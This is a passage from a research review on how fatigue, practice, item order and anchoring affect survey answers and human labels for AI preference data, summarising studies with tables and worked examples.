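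Several studies found that answers became more reliable as people learned the task, then less reliable as they tired. The decline began after six queries in a study by Hu, after nine in one by Caussade and colleagues, and after ten of 16 in one by Raffaelli and colleagues. Brazell and Louviere found a similar pattern in a survey with 96 queries. Bateman and colleagues found almost the reverse, with the least reliable answers in the middle and the most reliable at the sixteenth and last query.

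If learning and fatigue overlap, the scale at any point shows only their net effect. A scale that stays flat could mean that neither occurred, or that people were getting better at the task about as fast as they were tiring of it.

A flat average can also hide people who change a lot. *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments* (Campbell, Boeri and colleagues, 2015) looked for such people in a survey about protecting rare fish in an Irish lake. It divided the queries into early, middle and late phases and listed the ways a person might change between them, such as having different weights early on or noisier answers at the end. A model then estimated how many respondents followed each pattern. About two-thirds kept the same weights and the same scale throughout. Most of the others changed twice, after the early phase and again after the middle one.

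Campbell and colleagues interpret the early change as learning and the late one as fatigue, but someone whose weights change near the end may instead have reconsidered. Whatever the cause, allowing for these patterns changed their estimates of what people would pay, although it made little difference in the travel surveys.

Differences in how much people tire matter more to a system that learns one person's values than to a survey of a population. Suppose that a third of people tire so badly that their scale halves, while the rest are unaffected. On a query where A leads by 1, the share of respondents who pick A falls from 73% to 69%. An analyst who pooled the answers would estimate that the scale had fallen by only 18%. That error may be tolerable for an average, but a personal assistant that used this estimate would badly overestimate how much it had learned from a tired person's late answers.

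Differences between people can also distort tests for fatigue. In *Learning and Fatigue Effects Revisited*, a study of how Poles value their forests, Czajkowski, Giergiczny and Greene (2014) found that the apparent size of learning and fatigue effects depended on whether the model allowed people to differ in their weights and scale. They consider this an important reason why studies disagree. Their 2012 working paper adds that the problem is especially bad when the analysis uses too few queries.

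In the Atlanta surveys, whether the scale appeared to change between queries depended on the model. When Hess and colleagues assumed that everyone had the same weights, giving each query its own scale significantly improved the fit in the second and third samples but not in the first. When they let the weights differ between people, it significantly improved the fit only in the first. Neither model showed the scale falling significantly.

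Almost all of this research uses hypothetical choices, and people might take more care if they had to live with the result. Jiang, Penn and Hu (2025), in *Learning and Fatigue in Real Discrete Choice Experiments*, compared real and hypothetical choices in the same setting. They found no significant learning or fatigue in any of their three datasets, and no significant difference between the two kinds of choice.

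### Signs of satisficing

The survey researcher Jon Krosnick popularised the term satisficing for giving an answer that is good enough instead of working out the best one. Respondents may rush (speeding), leave questions blank, or give the same answer all the way down a grid of questions (straight-lining). In a choice experiment, they might always pick the option on the left or look at only one feature. The Danish non-commuters did something like this on their first query, so satisficing isn't always a result of fatigue.

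In *The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2018) tested whether satisficing builds up over a survey. They showed people 30 pairs of imaginary candidates for US president, far more than most political surveys do. About 4,900 respondents came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and were paid $1.25. Another 1,600 came from a commercial survey panel. Each person saw between 4 and 20 features, always including the candidates' education and party.

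The researchers reasoned that people who had stopped paying attention would respond less to these features, so they measured how much each one changed the chance that people picked a candidate. They also calculated R², the share of the variation in choices that the two features explained together. The table shows the results for Mechanical Turk.

| Measure | 1st pair | 2nd pair | 30th pair |
|---|---|---|---|
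| Effect of education (percentage points) | 18.6 | 15.2 | 14.0 |
| Effect of party (percentage points) | 26.3 | 23.8 | 23.3 |
| R² for both features | 10.4% | 7.9% | 7.5% |

Most of the decline came between the first pair and the second, which is too soon for fatigue. The figures changed little over the next 28 pairs, and the commercial panel showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that people can answer dozens of short, familiar queries without much loss.

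A steady party effect doesn't prove that people were still reading the whole table, because bored voters who looked only at the candidate's party would make that effect larger. The education result is more convincing, because few people would judge a candidate by education alone.

A follow-up, *Beyond the breaking point?* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2019), varied the number of features instead of the number of pairs. People judged 15 pairs described by four core features plus a varying number of extra ones. Extra features can change the answers for a reason unrelated to effort. For instance, people may use a candidate's party to guess their views on health care, and stop doing so once the table states those views. To avoid this, the researchers first asked other people to guess the extra features from the core ones, and selected extras that people couldn't guess. For the longest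 tables, they added others that they expected to be just as unrelated to the core ones.

With Senate candidates, most of the extra attributes were trivia, such as the name of a famous relative. Sharing the respondent's party raised a candidate's chances by 19.8 points with no extras, and by at least 14.7 points with any number up to 35. With hotel rooms, the extra attributes were things guests might care about, such as what the pillows were made of. Adding 18 of them reduced the effect of an ocean view from 17.5 points to 8.2, and the effect of paid internet also fell by more than half.

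Some of this decline would occur even if guests paid perfect attention to the long hotel tables. Suppose an ocean view gives a room a lead of 1, so that a person with a scale of 1 picks it 73% of the time. If other features also favour one room or the other by 2, at random, the person will pick the room with the view only 61% of the time on average, because those features often outweigh the view. Bansak and colleagues found a similar decline when people rated each room separately, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

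The longest of these experiments had 144 queries. Gajderowicz and Grotkowska (2019), in *Polarization of Tastes*, gave Polish students and recent graduates nine sessions of 16 queries. In each query, they ranked four job offers and the option of taking none of them. Of the 801 people who started, 643 finished. Queries took about 72 seconds each on average, so a session took about 19 minutes.

Gajderowicz and Grotkowska found that people's estimated weights spread further apart as they answered more queries. Earlier researchers had treated such spread as growing inconsistency, but individuals in this study were fairly consistent with themselves, so Gajderowicz and Grotkowska concluded that they were settling into different preferences. The participants could rest between sessions, however, so the study doesn't show that anyone could answer 144 queries in one sitting.

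### When interviews run for hours

The evidence from ordinary questionnaires is less encouraging. In *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, Galesic and Bosnjak (2009) put the blocks of a web survey in random order, so the same questions came early for some people and late for others. Late answers were faster, shorter and more uniform. People also skipped more questions near the end, according to Revilla and Hoehne's (2020) summary of the study.

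Galesic and Bosnjak also told people in advance that the survey would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes. According to *Do shorter stated survey length and inclusion of a QR code* (2020), 75% responded when told 10 minutes, 65% when told 20 and 62% when told 30. A larger query budget per person can therefore reduce the number of people who start. Those who agree to a long session may also be unusually patient, so their results would underestimate how much other people would tire.

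Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exhaustive or Exhausting?*, studied much longer interviews. Their team visited about 5,600 people in rural Liberia and Malawi and asked them about their households for two and a half to three hours. After a fixed opening, three blocks of questions came in random order, so the questions on spending began between about 91 and 116 minutes into the interview.

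With each extra hour, people became 10% to 19% less likely to report an item from a fixed list, such as a food they had bought. When they had to come up with the items themselves, such as gifts of money to others, the number they reported fell by 26% to 64%. These ranges cover only the categories with a statistically significant effect, and several others, including savings, loans and durable goods, showed no clear effect.

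Reported food spending fell by 25% per hour of delay, twice as fast as the number of foods reported, so people seem to have reported smaller amounts as well as fewer items. The hourly figures are extrapolations, since no version of the survey delayed the food questions by more than about 25 minutes. A delay of that length implies a drop of about a tenth in reported spending.

Jeong and colleagues couldn't see when the decline began, because the first of the randomly ordered blocks started well over an hour into the interview. Their phone surveys, which lasted 30 to 40 minutes, give a better idea of the timing. The questions on spending started about 3 minutes into the call for some people and 15 minutes in for others. Jeong and colleagues estimate that the later start reduced the number of foods people reported by about 9%. In Ethiopia, Abay and colleagues found that a 15-minute delay in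 a phone survey cut the variety of foods people reported by 8% to 17%. But Laajaj and Macours randomised the order of skill tests for farmers in western Kenya and found no effect.

People in household surveys can satisfice by answering "no" to finish sooner, since every "yes" leads to more questions about the item. Jeong and colleagues tried to distinguish this from mental tiredness. The people in the phone surveys had already completed the questionnaire many times, so anyone inclined to do this should have done it from the start of the call. Their answers still became less complete as the call went on, which suggests tiredness. But people also left out livestock, which they were unlikely to forget, and that suggests satisficing. The researchers concluded that both probably contributed, and noted that the interviewers were also getting tired.

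Errors from this kind of fatigue don't average out, because people leave things out far more often than they invent them. The errors can also affect some groups more than others. In *Are we done yet?* (2021), Ambler, Herskowitz and Maredia randomised the order in which respondents in rural Ghana described the work of each member of their household. Moving a person one place down the list reduced the number of activities reported for them by 2.2%. Overall, the survey missed about one activity in twelve, and closer to one in nine for women and young people. Women and young people tended to come later in the list, and a later place also led respondents to leave out more of their work than of other people's.

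### Does deciding use up a mental resource?

The best-known psychological explanation for respondent fatigue is ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource, so effort on one task leaves less for the next. Some psychologists extended the theory to decisions and called the result decision fatigue. In a typical laboratory experiment, people who first did a tedious task that required suppressing a habit did worse on an unrelated test than people given an easier first task.

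The effect nearly disappeared when many laboratories followed the same plan. Hagger and colleagues (2016) combined results from 23 laboratories and more than 2,000 people and found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Vohs, one of the theory's proponents, led another attempt with 36 laboratories and about 3,500 people. In 2021 her team reported an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, also not statistically significant.

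These results seriously weaken the idea that a few minutes of hard thinking drain a general store of willpower. They are much less relevant to a third hour of questions about household spending, because the experiments used short tasks and tested whether effort on one affected performance on another. Survey fatigue builds up over a long stretch of the same activity, and boredom could produce it without any resource running out.

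Evidence from the workplace is also divided. In *Decision Fatigue and Heuristic Analyst Forecasts*, Hirshleifer, Levi and colleagues studied financial analysts who issue several forecasts in a day. The more forecasts an analyst had already issued, the less accurate the next one was and the closer it stayed to other analysts' predictions. Copying the consensus is a shortcut much like satisficing. But the order of the forecasts was not randomly assigned. If analysts start with the companies they know best, their later forecasts will be worse even without fatigue.

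Healthcare is a cleaner test, because staff often have to take cases as they arrive. Andersson and colleagues (2025) studied a large set of records from a Swedish telephone health service, where nurses judge how urgently callers need care, and found no evidence of decision fatigue. But trained nurses making consequential decisions may keep up their standards for reasons that don't apply to a bored survey respondent earning $1.25.

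### Why some people tire sooner

The number of queries is a poor guide to fatigue, because one query can take a few seconds and another more than a minute. At 20 seconds each, 30 pairs of candidates take only ten minutes. That alone could explain much of the gap between the choice experiments and the household interviews, but not all of it, because people in the phone surveys were already leaving out foods within the first 15 minutes.

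Those respondents had to search their memories, while someone choosing between two candidates can see all the information on the screen. Effort also seems to affect fatigue within choice experiments. In the UK rail survey, people traded travel time against cost, and each of these against the number of accidents. Their answers to the accident questions were noisier from the start than their answers about time and cost, and this gap widened later in the survey, even though answer quality did not decline overall. Adaptive questioning is therefore likely to tire people sooner, because as the interview goes on it increasingly asks them to choose between options they value almost equally.

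Pay and motivation probably matter too, but there is less evidence for them. Mechanical Turk workers depend on requesters approving their work, which gives them a reason to stay careful. In the follow-up on Senate candidates, their choices followed the core features more closely than the commercial panel's did. But the two groups also differ in many other ways, including how many surveys they have taken. None of these experiments randomised pay, so they can't show whether a higher fee would produce more good answers, or how much longer AI data labellers would stay accurate if they earned more.

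The effect of fatigue on the data depends on which shortcuts respondents can take. In a household interview, answering "no" saves several minutes, so tired respondents say it too often and the totals come out too low. In a choice between two patients, either answer takes one click, so a tired person can save effort only by thinking less. If they click at random, the estimated scale falls, and the per-query test can detect it. If they look only at the number of dependents and ignore everything else, their choices become easier to predict, and the estimated scale may rise.

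## Do people who label data for AI drift as they work?

People who label data for AI often repeat one task for much longer than a survey lasts. They sort posts into categories, score translations or choose the better of two chatbot responses, sometimes for weeks. If their standards drift, a model trained on their labels can learn the drift. Most measurements of drift come from people who judge one text at a time, and not all of these findings apply to comparisons between responses.

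### Fifty tweets in a row

In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) looked for drift in the labels of 3,000 tweets. They divided the tweets at random into batches of 50 and recruited 908 Americans through Prolific, an online research panel. Each person worked through one batch, deciding whether each tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. Fifteen people labelled each batch, three in each of five screen layouts.

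People were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. Beck and colleagues suggest fatigue or boredom, but they couldn't test that explanation. People might also object less to an insult after reading many others. The study couldn't show whether the decline continues after 50 tweets, and annotators often label many more than that.

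The researchers acknowledge a weakness in the design. They shuffled the tweets within each batch, but all fifteen people who labelled a batch saw them in the same order. Across the 60 batches, the 60 tweets shown first were therefore different from the 60 shown fiftieth. If the later tweets happened to be milder, the labels would decline even if nobody's standards had changed.

This also makes the result less certain than it looks. The published margins of error are about as wide as they would be if all 44,550 labels were independent, but people labelling the same tweet tend to agree. If any two labels for a tweet had a correlation of 0.3, the true margins would be more than twice as wide. The decline in offensive labels would then still be statistically significant, but the decline in hate speech labels would not.

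### How the screen changes the labels

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had collected these labels for *Annotation Sensitivity*, a study of screen layouts. The table shows their label rates and the declines, in percentage points, that Beck and colleagues estimated from the first tweet to the fiftieth. An asterisk marks a statistically significant decline.

| Layout | Called offensive | Called hateful | Decline in offensive | Decline in hateful |
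|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 5.9* | 1.9 |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 5.3* | 1.5 |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 6.8* | 3.4* |
| All 50 tweets for hate speech, then all 50 for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| All 50 tweets for offensive language, then all 50 for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 3.2 | 5.8* |

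Kern and colleagues suspect that the one-screen layout is the most common in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks. It also produced the fewest labels of either kind. Changing the layout changed the share of tweets labeled offensive by up to 7.4 percentage points, more than the average drift over a whole batch.

In the last two layouts, both groups went through the same tweets twice, so drift can be tested without depending on which tweets came late. People called 59.0% of tweets offensive when they answered that question on the first pass and 54.4% when they answered it on the second. For hate speech, the figures were 33.5% and 31.8%. Both differences are consistent with people applying labels less readily as they go on, but by the second pass they had already read every tweet once, and familiarity could have the same effect.

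Kern and colleagues then trained copies of BERT, a small language model, on the labels from each layout. The copies trained on one-screen labels were the worst at predicting offensive language, with a balanced accuracy of 77.2%, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. They did worst even when tested on labels from their own layout, so different standards between layouts can't fully explain the gap. For hate speech, they did about as well as the others.

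### When one item affects the next

Annotators can also react to whatever they have just seen. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, measured this with the model

score = β₀ + β₁ × score the person gave the previous item + β₂ × reference score

The reference score comes from experts, or from the average of many workers, and stands in for the item's real quality. If people judged every item on its own merits, β₁ would be zero.

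In tasks with two possible answers, workers tended not to repeat their previous answer (β₁ was negative). When reasonably accurate workers had to say which of two events happened first, their odds of giving an answer were about 43% lower if they had just given it. Mathur and colleagues suggest that people may expect the answers to alternate, as gamblers expect red after a run of black, or that a clear case may make the next one look weaker by contrast.

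When people scored translations from 0 to 100, β₁ was positive, so a translation tended to score higher if it followed a good one. The effect was weak among reliable workers, at 0.03, and about six times as strong among those who failed the quality checks. Among reliable workers it also shrank, from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-item batch to 0.015 in the last third. If tiredness made them rely on the previous score, the effect should have grown. They were probably getting used to the scale.

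Averaging over more people did not remove the bias, because everyone saw the same order. In one worker's scores, translations that followed a high-scoring one came out 0.18 standard deviations above those that followed a low-scoring one. In the average of 15 workers, the gap was still 0.12. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order.

An adaptive learner can't freely randomize the order of items, because it chooses the order itself. Beck's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Improving Annotation Quality*, recommends weighing the bias from a non-random order against the savings from active learning.

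### Getting better with practice

Drift can also be an improvement. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to spot 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-written dialogues. Some were psychologists or communication experts, and the others were teachers, parents and adolescents. Each person labelled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 175 more over the next two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch. Any change between the two rounds therefore came from the annotators, not the texts.

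The average time per dialogue fell from 6.6 minutes to 5.9, and annotators became more confident in their answers. Agreement between them barely changed, from 0.319 to 0.327 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose slightly more among the experts, from 0.383 to 0.405, and not at all among the others.

Markiewicz and colleagues also tested how useful the labels were for AI. They gave the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 30 labelled dialogues as examples and had it label the main set. Its answers overlapped with the annotators' by 52.1% on average when the examples had early labels, and by 53.6% when they had late ones. For a smaller model fine-tuned on the labels, the overlap was 26.8% with early labels and 27.5% with late ones.

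These gains are small, and they were no larger than the noise when the researchers required only two of the five annotators to spot a technique, rather than three. The test labels also came from the same annotators, so a higher score shows that the late labels fitted their usual habits, not necessarily that they were correct. The annotators had a question-and-answer session after the first 30 dialogues, which may have helped as much as the practice did.

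The annotators' ratings of their own workload rose by about a fifth between the rounds, even though they worked faster. Speed is therefore a poor sign of how tired people are. *Error Span Annotation* (2024), a study of people marking errors in translations, also found that annotators sped up slightly over time and attributed this to learning.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer project, in which three students labelled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative or neutral. Their agreement fell from 0.92 to 0.60 over seven batches and about ten weeks. Two of the students gave longer and longer runs of the same label, a sign that they were labelling without much thought. All three also got faster, but mostly before agreement collapsed, and they were no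 more likely to agree on a tweet when they answered slowly.

Agreement depended most on how far apart in time the three students labelled a tweet. It was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when the first and last labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend having annotators work through each batch in the same short window. But the gaps were shortest in the early batches, so the effect of the gaps is hard to separate from any change over time. Students who labelled a tweet within a minute of each other may also have been sitting together and talking. The later batches coincided with end-of-term deadlines, so other work may have tired the students more than the labelling did.

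### Predicting mistakes from the session

Companies that employ many annotators can check whether mistakes build up during a session. Peters, Hashemi and Rae (2023), then at Apple, did something close to this in *Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks*. They trained a model to predict annotation errors using 42,611 expert-audited ratings of search results by 751 annotators. The model's inputs included each task's place in the session and the time since the session began. Given one wrong rating and one right one, the model rated the wrong one as more likely to be an error 65% to 75% of the time, depending on the product.

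The annotator's past error rate and experience were among the most useful inputs. Session context contributed, but Peters and colleagues don't list it among the strongest predictors. This suggests that who the annotator was mattered more than how long they had been working. The comparison may understate fatigue because tired people can stop working, and because the time spent on each task, which was also an input, could capture some of fatigue's effect.

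### People comparing chatbot responses

Some of the drift seen when people label single responses should cancel out when they compare two. An annotator who grows more tolerant of rudeness will probably tolerate it more in both responses. If this raises the utility of both equally, the choice stays the same. Drift still matters if the annotator starts to favour the response on the left, stops reading to the end, or cares less about accuracy than before.

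Very little published research directly measures whether people drift as they label data. One exception, *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025), reports that label quality declined over long sessions of side-by-side labelling, and declined less with a new answer format than with a simple choice. But only five people used each format, so one unusually steady annotator could account for the difference.

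*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a study in which seven students compared 60 pairs of AI-written stories. Their pace stayed stable throughout, which might suggest that they didn't tire, but it doesn't show that they read carefully. The fastest reader took a median of 108 seconds per pair to read 800 to 1,200 words and make six judgments. Readers agreed with each other only 53.8% of the time, when chance would give 50%. This low agreement doesn't prove that they were careless, because the stories were close in quality and tastes differ.

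Repeating a comparison better shows how reliable one person is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot responses again after three days. They favoured the same response 68% of the time, or 74% when they had first called it much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. This fits the earlier point that near-ties produce the least reliable answers. Such inconsistency limits how much any one answer can reveal, but the result doesn't show whether answers get worse within a session.

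Without such measurements, project managers set limits by asking annotators how they feel. *BanglaMemeX* (2026), a collection of labelled memes, limited annotators to blocks of 45 to 50 minutes and 40 to 50 memes a day, because they said their attention slipped beyond that. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), people analysing political arguments reported a marked drop in quality after two hours a day. The professionals who compared responses for *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, worked eight hours a day but completed only about 40 three-way comparisons, or one every 12 minutes. These limits are sensible precautions, but none comes from an experiment that varied the length of the working day.

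Projects also use quality checks. For the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), annotators had to pass attention tests and explain 28% of their choices in writing, and the researchers removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed checks. Such checks are better at catching people who don't try than at catching conscientious annotators whose standards shift slowly.

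Averaging would also fail to remove a shift that many annotators share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives the example of a dataset where 20% of the labels come from people under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of response. This raises that kind of response's share of choices across the whole dataset by 3 percentage points, however many labels the developers collect. The numbers are illustrative, and the researchers present the effect as a hypothesis to test.

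Outsiders can rarely test whether annotators drift, because preference datasets usually leave out how long each person had been working, when they took breaks and how much they had already done. Many datasets also don't reliably identify the annotator. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) add in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the most widely used datasets seldom have the same person judge the same response twice. To measure drift, researchers would need to know who gave each label and in what order, and to show some pairs early to some annotators and late to others.

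## Do earlier questions change later answers?

Since the 1940s, pollsters have compared answers to the same question when it is placed early and late. In 1948, they asked Americans whether the United States should let Communist reporters into the country to send home the news as they saw it. 37% said yes when this question came first, and 73% said yes when they had first been asked whether a Communist country should let in American reporters. When the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1980, the figures were 55% and 75%.

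Researchers call an order effect assimilation when an answer moves towards what came before, and contrast when it moves away. The answers about reporters show assimilation. Contrast would occur if a kidney patient with one dependent seemed to have a weaker claim because the previous patient had four. An order effect isn't always a mistake. People who had just demanded access for American reporters probably saw that fairness required the same for Communist reporters. That is a good reason to say yes, and the people who got the Communist question first may not have thought of it.

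### Prices from a social security number

Other order effects are harder to defend. Anchoring, the influence of an earlier number or option on a later judgment, can occur even when the number is irrelevant. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 MBA students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each. They had a reason to answer carefully, because they could end up buying a product based on one of the two answers, chosen at random. The table shows the average amounts for four of the products.

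| Product | Students with the lowest fifth of numbers | Students with the highest fifth of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |

Each fifth contained only about 11 students, but the effect was statistically significant for every product. Students with the highest numbers offered about three times as much as those with the lowest. Yet both groups valued the rare wine about 35% more than the average one, and over 95% of all students valued the keyboard more than the trackball. Ariely and colleagues call this coherent arbitrariness because the overall price level is arbitrary but the relative prices make sense.

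They suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices instead of a single value. Suppose a student would consider anything from $5 to $30 for the average wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. A price of $25 falls inside both ranges, so the student could accept or refuse it for either wine. But once the student agrees to pay $25 for the average wine, that decision becomes a precedent for later ones, and the rare wine must then be worth more than $25 to the student.

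Experience didn't weaken the effect. In another experiment, 132 people, mostly MIT students, listened to a high-pitched scream for 30 seconds. Some then said whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Over the next nine rounds, they named the lowest payment they would accept to hear it again. On average, the 50-cent group asked for 60 cents and the 10-cent group for 40 cents, and the gap didn't shrink over the nine rounds.

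The order of the questions can have a similar effect without any outside number. Ariely and colleagues had 90 students put a price on hearing the sound for 100, 300 and 600 seconds. Students who started with the shortest sound asked for $5.56 to hear the 300-second one, while students who started with the longest asked for $3.65. Both groups apparently picked a first price without much idea of what it should be, then raised or lowered it as the sounds got longer or shorter.

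The first price suggested to people can affect their later valuations more than the most recent one, even if it came with a different item. Ariely and colleagues played three different sounds to 44 students and suggested a new price with each. One group saw 10, 50 and 90 cents, and the other saw the same prices in reverse. For the third sound, the group that had started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents, and the group that had started at 90 asked for 63. Both groups had seen all three prices by then, so the order shouldn't have mattered if they had treated each price as a hint about what a sound was worth.

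After pricing the 100- to 600-second sounds, the students ranked the sound among everyday annoyances, such as missing a bus or running out of toothpaste. Neither their social security number nor the order of the sounds had a detectable effect on its rank. The arbitrary part seems to have been how the students converted annoyance into money, which is encouraging for learners that ask people to compare options.

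### Smaller effects in later studies

Later researchers had less success in moving prices with anchors. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, note that anchoring is robust in classic tasks, such as estimating a quantity, but inconsistent in studies of preferences. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies of how much people would pay for something or accept to part with it. They found a moderate effect overall, smaller than in the early studies. Effects were larger for anchors that weren't random and in experiments outside the laboratory.

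*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis that also covers other kinds of judgment, reports a large overall effect that remains after correction for publication bias. But it also finds small or no effects when the anchor is a random number. Li and colleagues found that paying people according to their answers made no discernible difference to anchoring, while the broader analysis links incentives to weaker anchoring.

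The social security experiment therefore probably overstates how much a meaningless number can change people's answers. This is only partly reassuring for adaptive questioning, because the numbers in an interview aren't meaningless to the person answering. Someone who sees a program offer a price of $40 can reasonably assume there was a reason for that price, and the evidence suggests that people respond more to anchors that seem informative.

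### Why a consistency check can't find the problem

Coherent arbitrariness matters for preference learning because researchers often judge answers by whether the answers are consistent with one another. Suppose a respondent in the kidney study cares about both dependents and work, but has never decided how many weekly hours of work should count as much as one dependent. Anything from 5 to 20 hours seems acceptable. The learner's first question compares one extra dependent with 12 extra weekly hours of work, and the respondent could choose either.

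If the respondent happens to favour the dependent, they now value a dependent at more than 12 hours. The next query sets one dependent against 16 hours, the respondent favours work, and the learner's estimate ends up at about 14 hours. If the first answer had gone the other way, the next query might have used 8 hours, the respondent might have favoured the dependent, and the estimate would have ended up at about 10. In both cases the answers are consistent, and repeating the first query at the end will produce the same answer. The logit model will also fit well, so the learner will estimate a high scale and assign little uncertainty to its result.

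Ariely and colleagues make the same point about transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. A person who accepts the rule and remembers every earlier choice will never break it, even if the first choice was arbitrary. Consistent answers therefore show only that the person has stuck to their earlier choices, although inconsistent ones show that something is wrong, such as inattention or a change of mind.

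### An adaptive interview with two questions

Economists have studied this problem most closely in a very short adaptive interview. One way they value things that nobody sells, such as cleaner rivers, is contingent valuation, in which they describe a change and ask people whether they would pay a given price for it. A single yes or no reveals little, so many surveys use a double-bounded format, which adds a second question whose price depends on the first answer. Someone who agrees to pay $40 might then be asked about $60, and someone who refuses might be asked about $20. If both answers reflect one fixed value, a yes to $40 followed by a no to $60 puts that value between the two prices.

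The first and second answers often imply different values. Cameron and Quiggin (1994), in *Estimation using contingent valuation data from a 'dichotomous choice with follow-up' questionnaire*, found that these values were highly correlated but not identical, and that treating them as identical could severely distort the estimate. In surveys about the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska, the second answers implied a significantly lower median value than the first.

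Herriges and Shogren (1996), in *Starting Point Bias in Dichotomous Choice Valuation with Follow-Up Questioning*, proposed that the first price acts as an anchor. In their model, the value behind the second answer is

V₂ = (1 − γ) × V₁ + γ × B₁

where V₁ is the person's original value, B₁ is the first price, and γ is the strength of the anchoring, from 0 to 1. Suppose γ is 0.3 and the first price is $40. Someone who originally valued the cleaner river at $65 says yes. Their value then slips to $57.50, so they refuse to pay $60, and the analyst wrongly concludes that they value it at less than $60. In fact, anyone who started with a value between $40 and about $69 would give the same two answers. On the other side, people whose original value was as low as about $11 would refuse $40 and then accept $20.

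The second answer therefore provides less information than it seems to. If γ were 1, the second answer would add no information, because everyone who accepted the first price would refuse the higher one and everyone who refused the first price would accept the lower one.

The analyst also estimates people's values as too close to the first price. In simulations, Herriges and Shogren found that this made the spread of values look too small but left the average correct. Alberini, Veronesi and Cooper (2005), in *Detecting Starting Point Bias in Dichotomous-Choice Contingent Valuation Surveys*, explain that the average stayed correct because the values were symmetrical and the first prices averaged about the same as the values. If the first prices had been too low on average, the estimated average would have been too low as well. When a system learns one person's values, errors in opposite directions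 can't cancel out, because each person sees only one first price.

Analysts can add γ to the model and estimate it, but Flachaire and Hollard (2006) note in *Controlling starting-point bias in double-bounded contingent valuation surveys* that earlier researchers who corrected for the effect lost the precision that the second question had added. Flachaire and Hollard propose a correction meant to keep that precision.

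It is also hard to tell whether a correction is necessary. The usual test checks whether people who saw different sets of prices seem to have different values. When Alberini and colleagues tried it on simulated data, it often missed real anchoring, and it gave false positives when the analyst had assumed the wrong shape for the distribution of values.

### What people would give up for perfect health

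A stronger test is to assign the first price at random and end with an open question. *Correcting for Starting Point Bias in the Elicitation of Willingness to Pay* (Burone and Leitner, 2025) did this in an online survey in Spain that kept 1,184 respondents after removing careless ones. People chose between their own life and one with perfect health but less money to spend. The first offer cut spending by 12.5%, 25% or 50%. The second offer was a larger or smaller cut, depending on their answer, and then they stated the largest cut they would accept.

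Based on the two choices alone, 46% of the people who started at 12.5% would give up more than a quarter of their spending for perfect health, compared with 60% of those who started at 25% and 69% of those who started at 50%. But random clicking could produce the same pattern, because people who start higher have to accept fewer times to end up above a quarter. Someone who flipped a coin for each answer would end up there 25% of the time with the lowest starting offer, 50% with the middle one and 75% with the highest.

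The open question avoids this because people could state any amount. Those who started low stated a cut 6.6 percentage points smaller than the middle group's, and those who started high stated one 9.9 points larger. Burone and Leitner estimate that raising the first offer by 10 points raised the final answer by about 3 to 4 points. The high starting offer had less effect on people with a university education and on those who could clearly imagine the choice. Before the survey gave people a chance to correct themselves, almost a third stated an amount outside the range implied by their own two choices.

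The effect of the second offer is harder to measure because people who value health highly accept the first offer and so get a higher second one. Their final answers would be high even if the second offer had no influence on them. After adjusting for this, Burone and Leitner found no statistically significant effect of the second offer. That fits Ariely and colleagues' finding that the first price matters most.

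Conflicting answers can have causes other than anchoring. A person who has agreed to pay $40 may feel cheated when the price rises to $60, suspect that the government is wasting money, or start to bargain. Bateman, Day and colleagues (2006), in *Incentive compatibility and procedural invariance testing*, explain how to tell some of these explanations apart. Feeling cheated should make people refuse a higher second price without affecting their response to a lower one, whereas anchoring on the first price should also make them more willing to accept a lower one. DeShazo found in an earlier study of double-bounded surveys that the first pattern fitted better.

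Some surveys announce both prices in advance to avoid the unpleasant surprise. When Bateman, Day and colleagues tested this, people's willingness to pay a given price still depended on whether it came first or second, which they attributed to strategic answers. This problem should be smaller when people choose between two kidney patients, since there is no price to bargain over, but an earlier choice can still set a precedent for later ones.

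### Does practice help?

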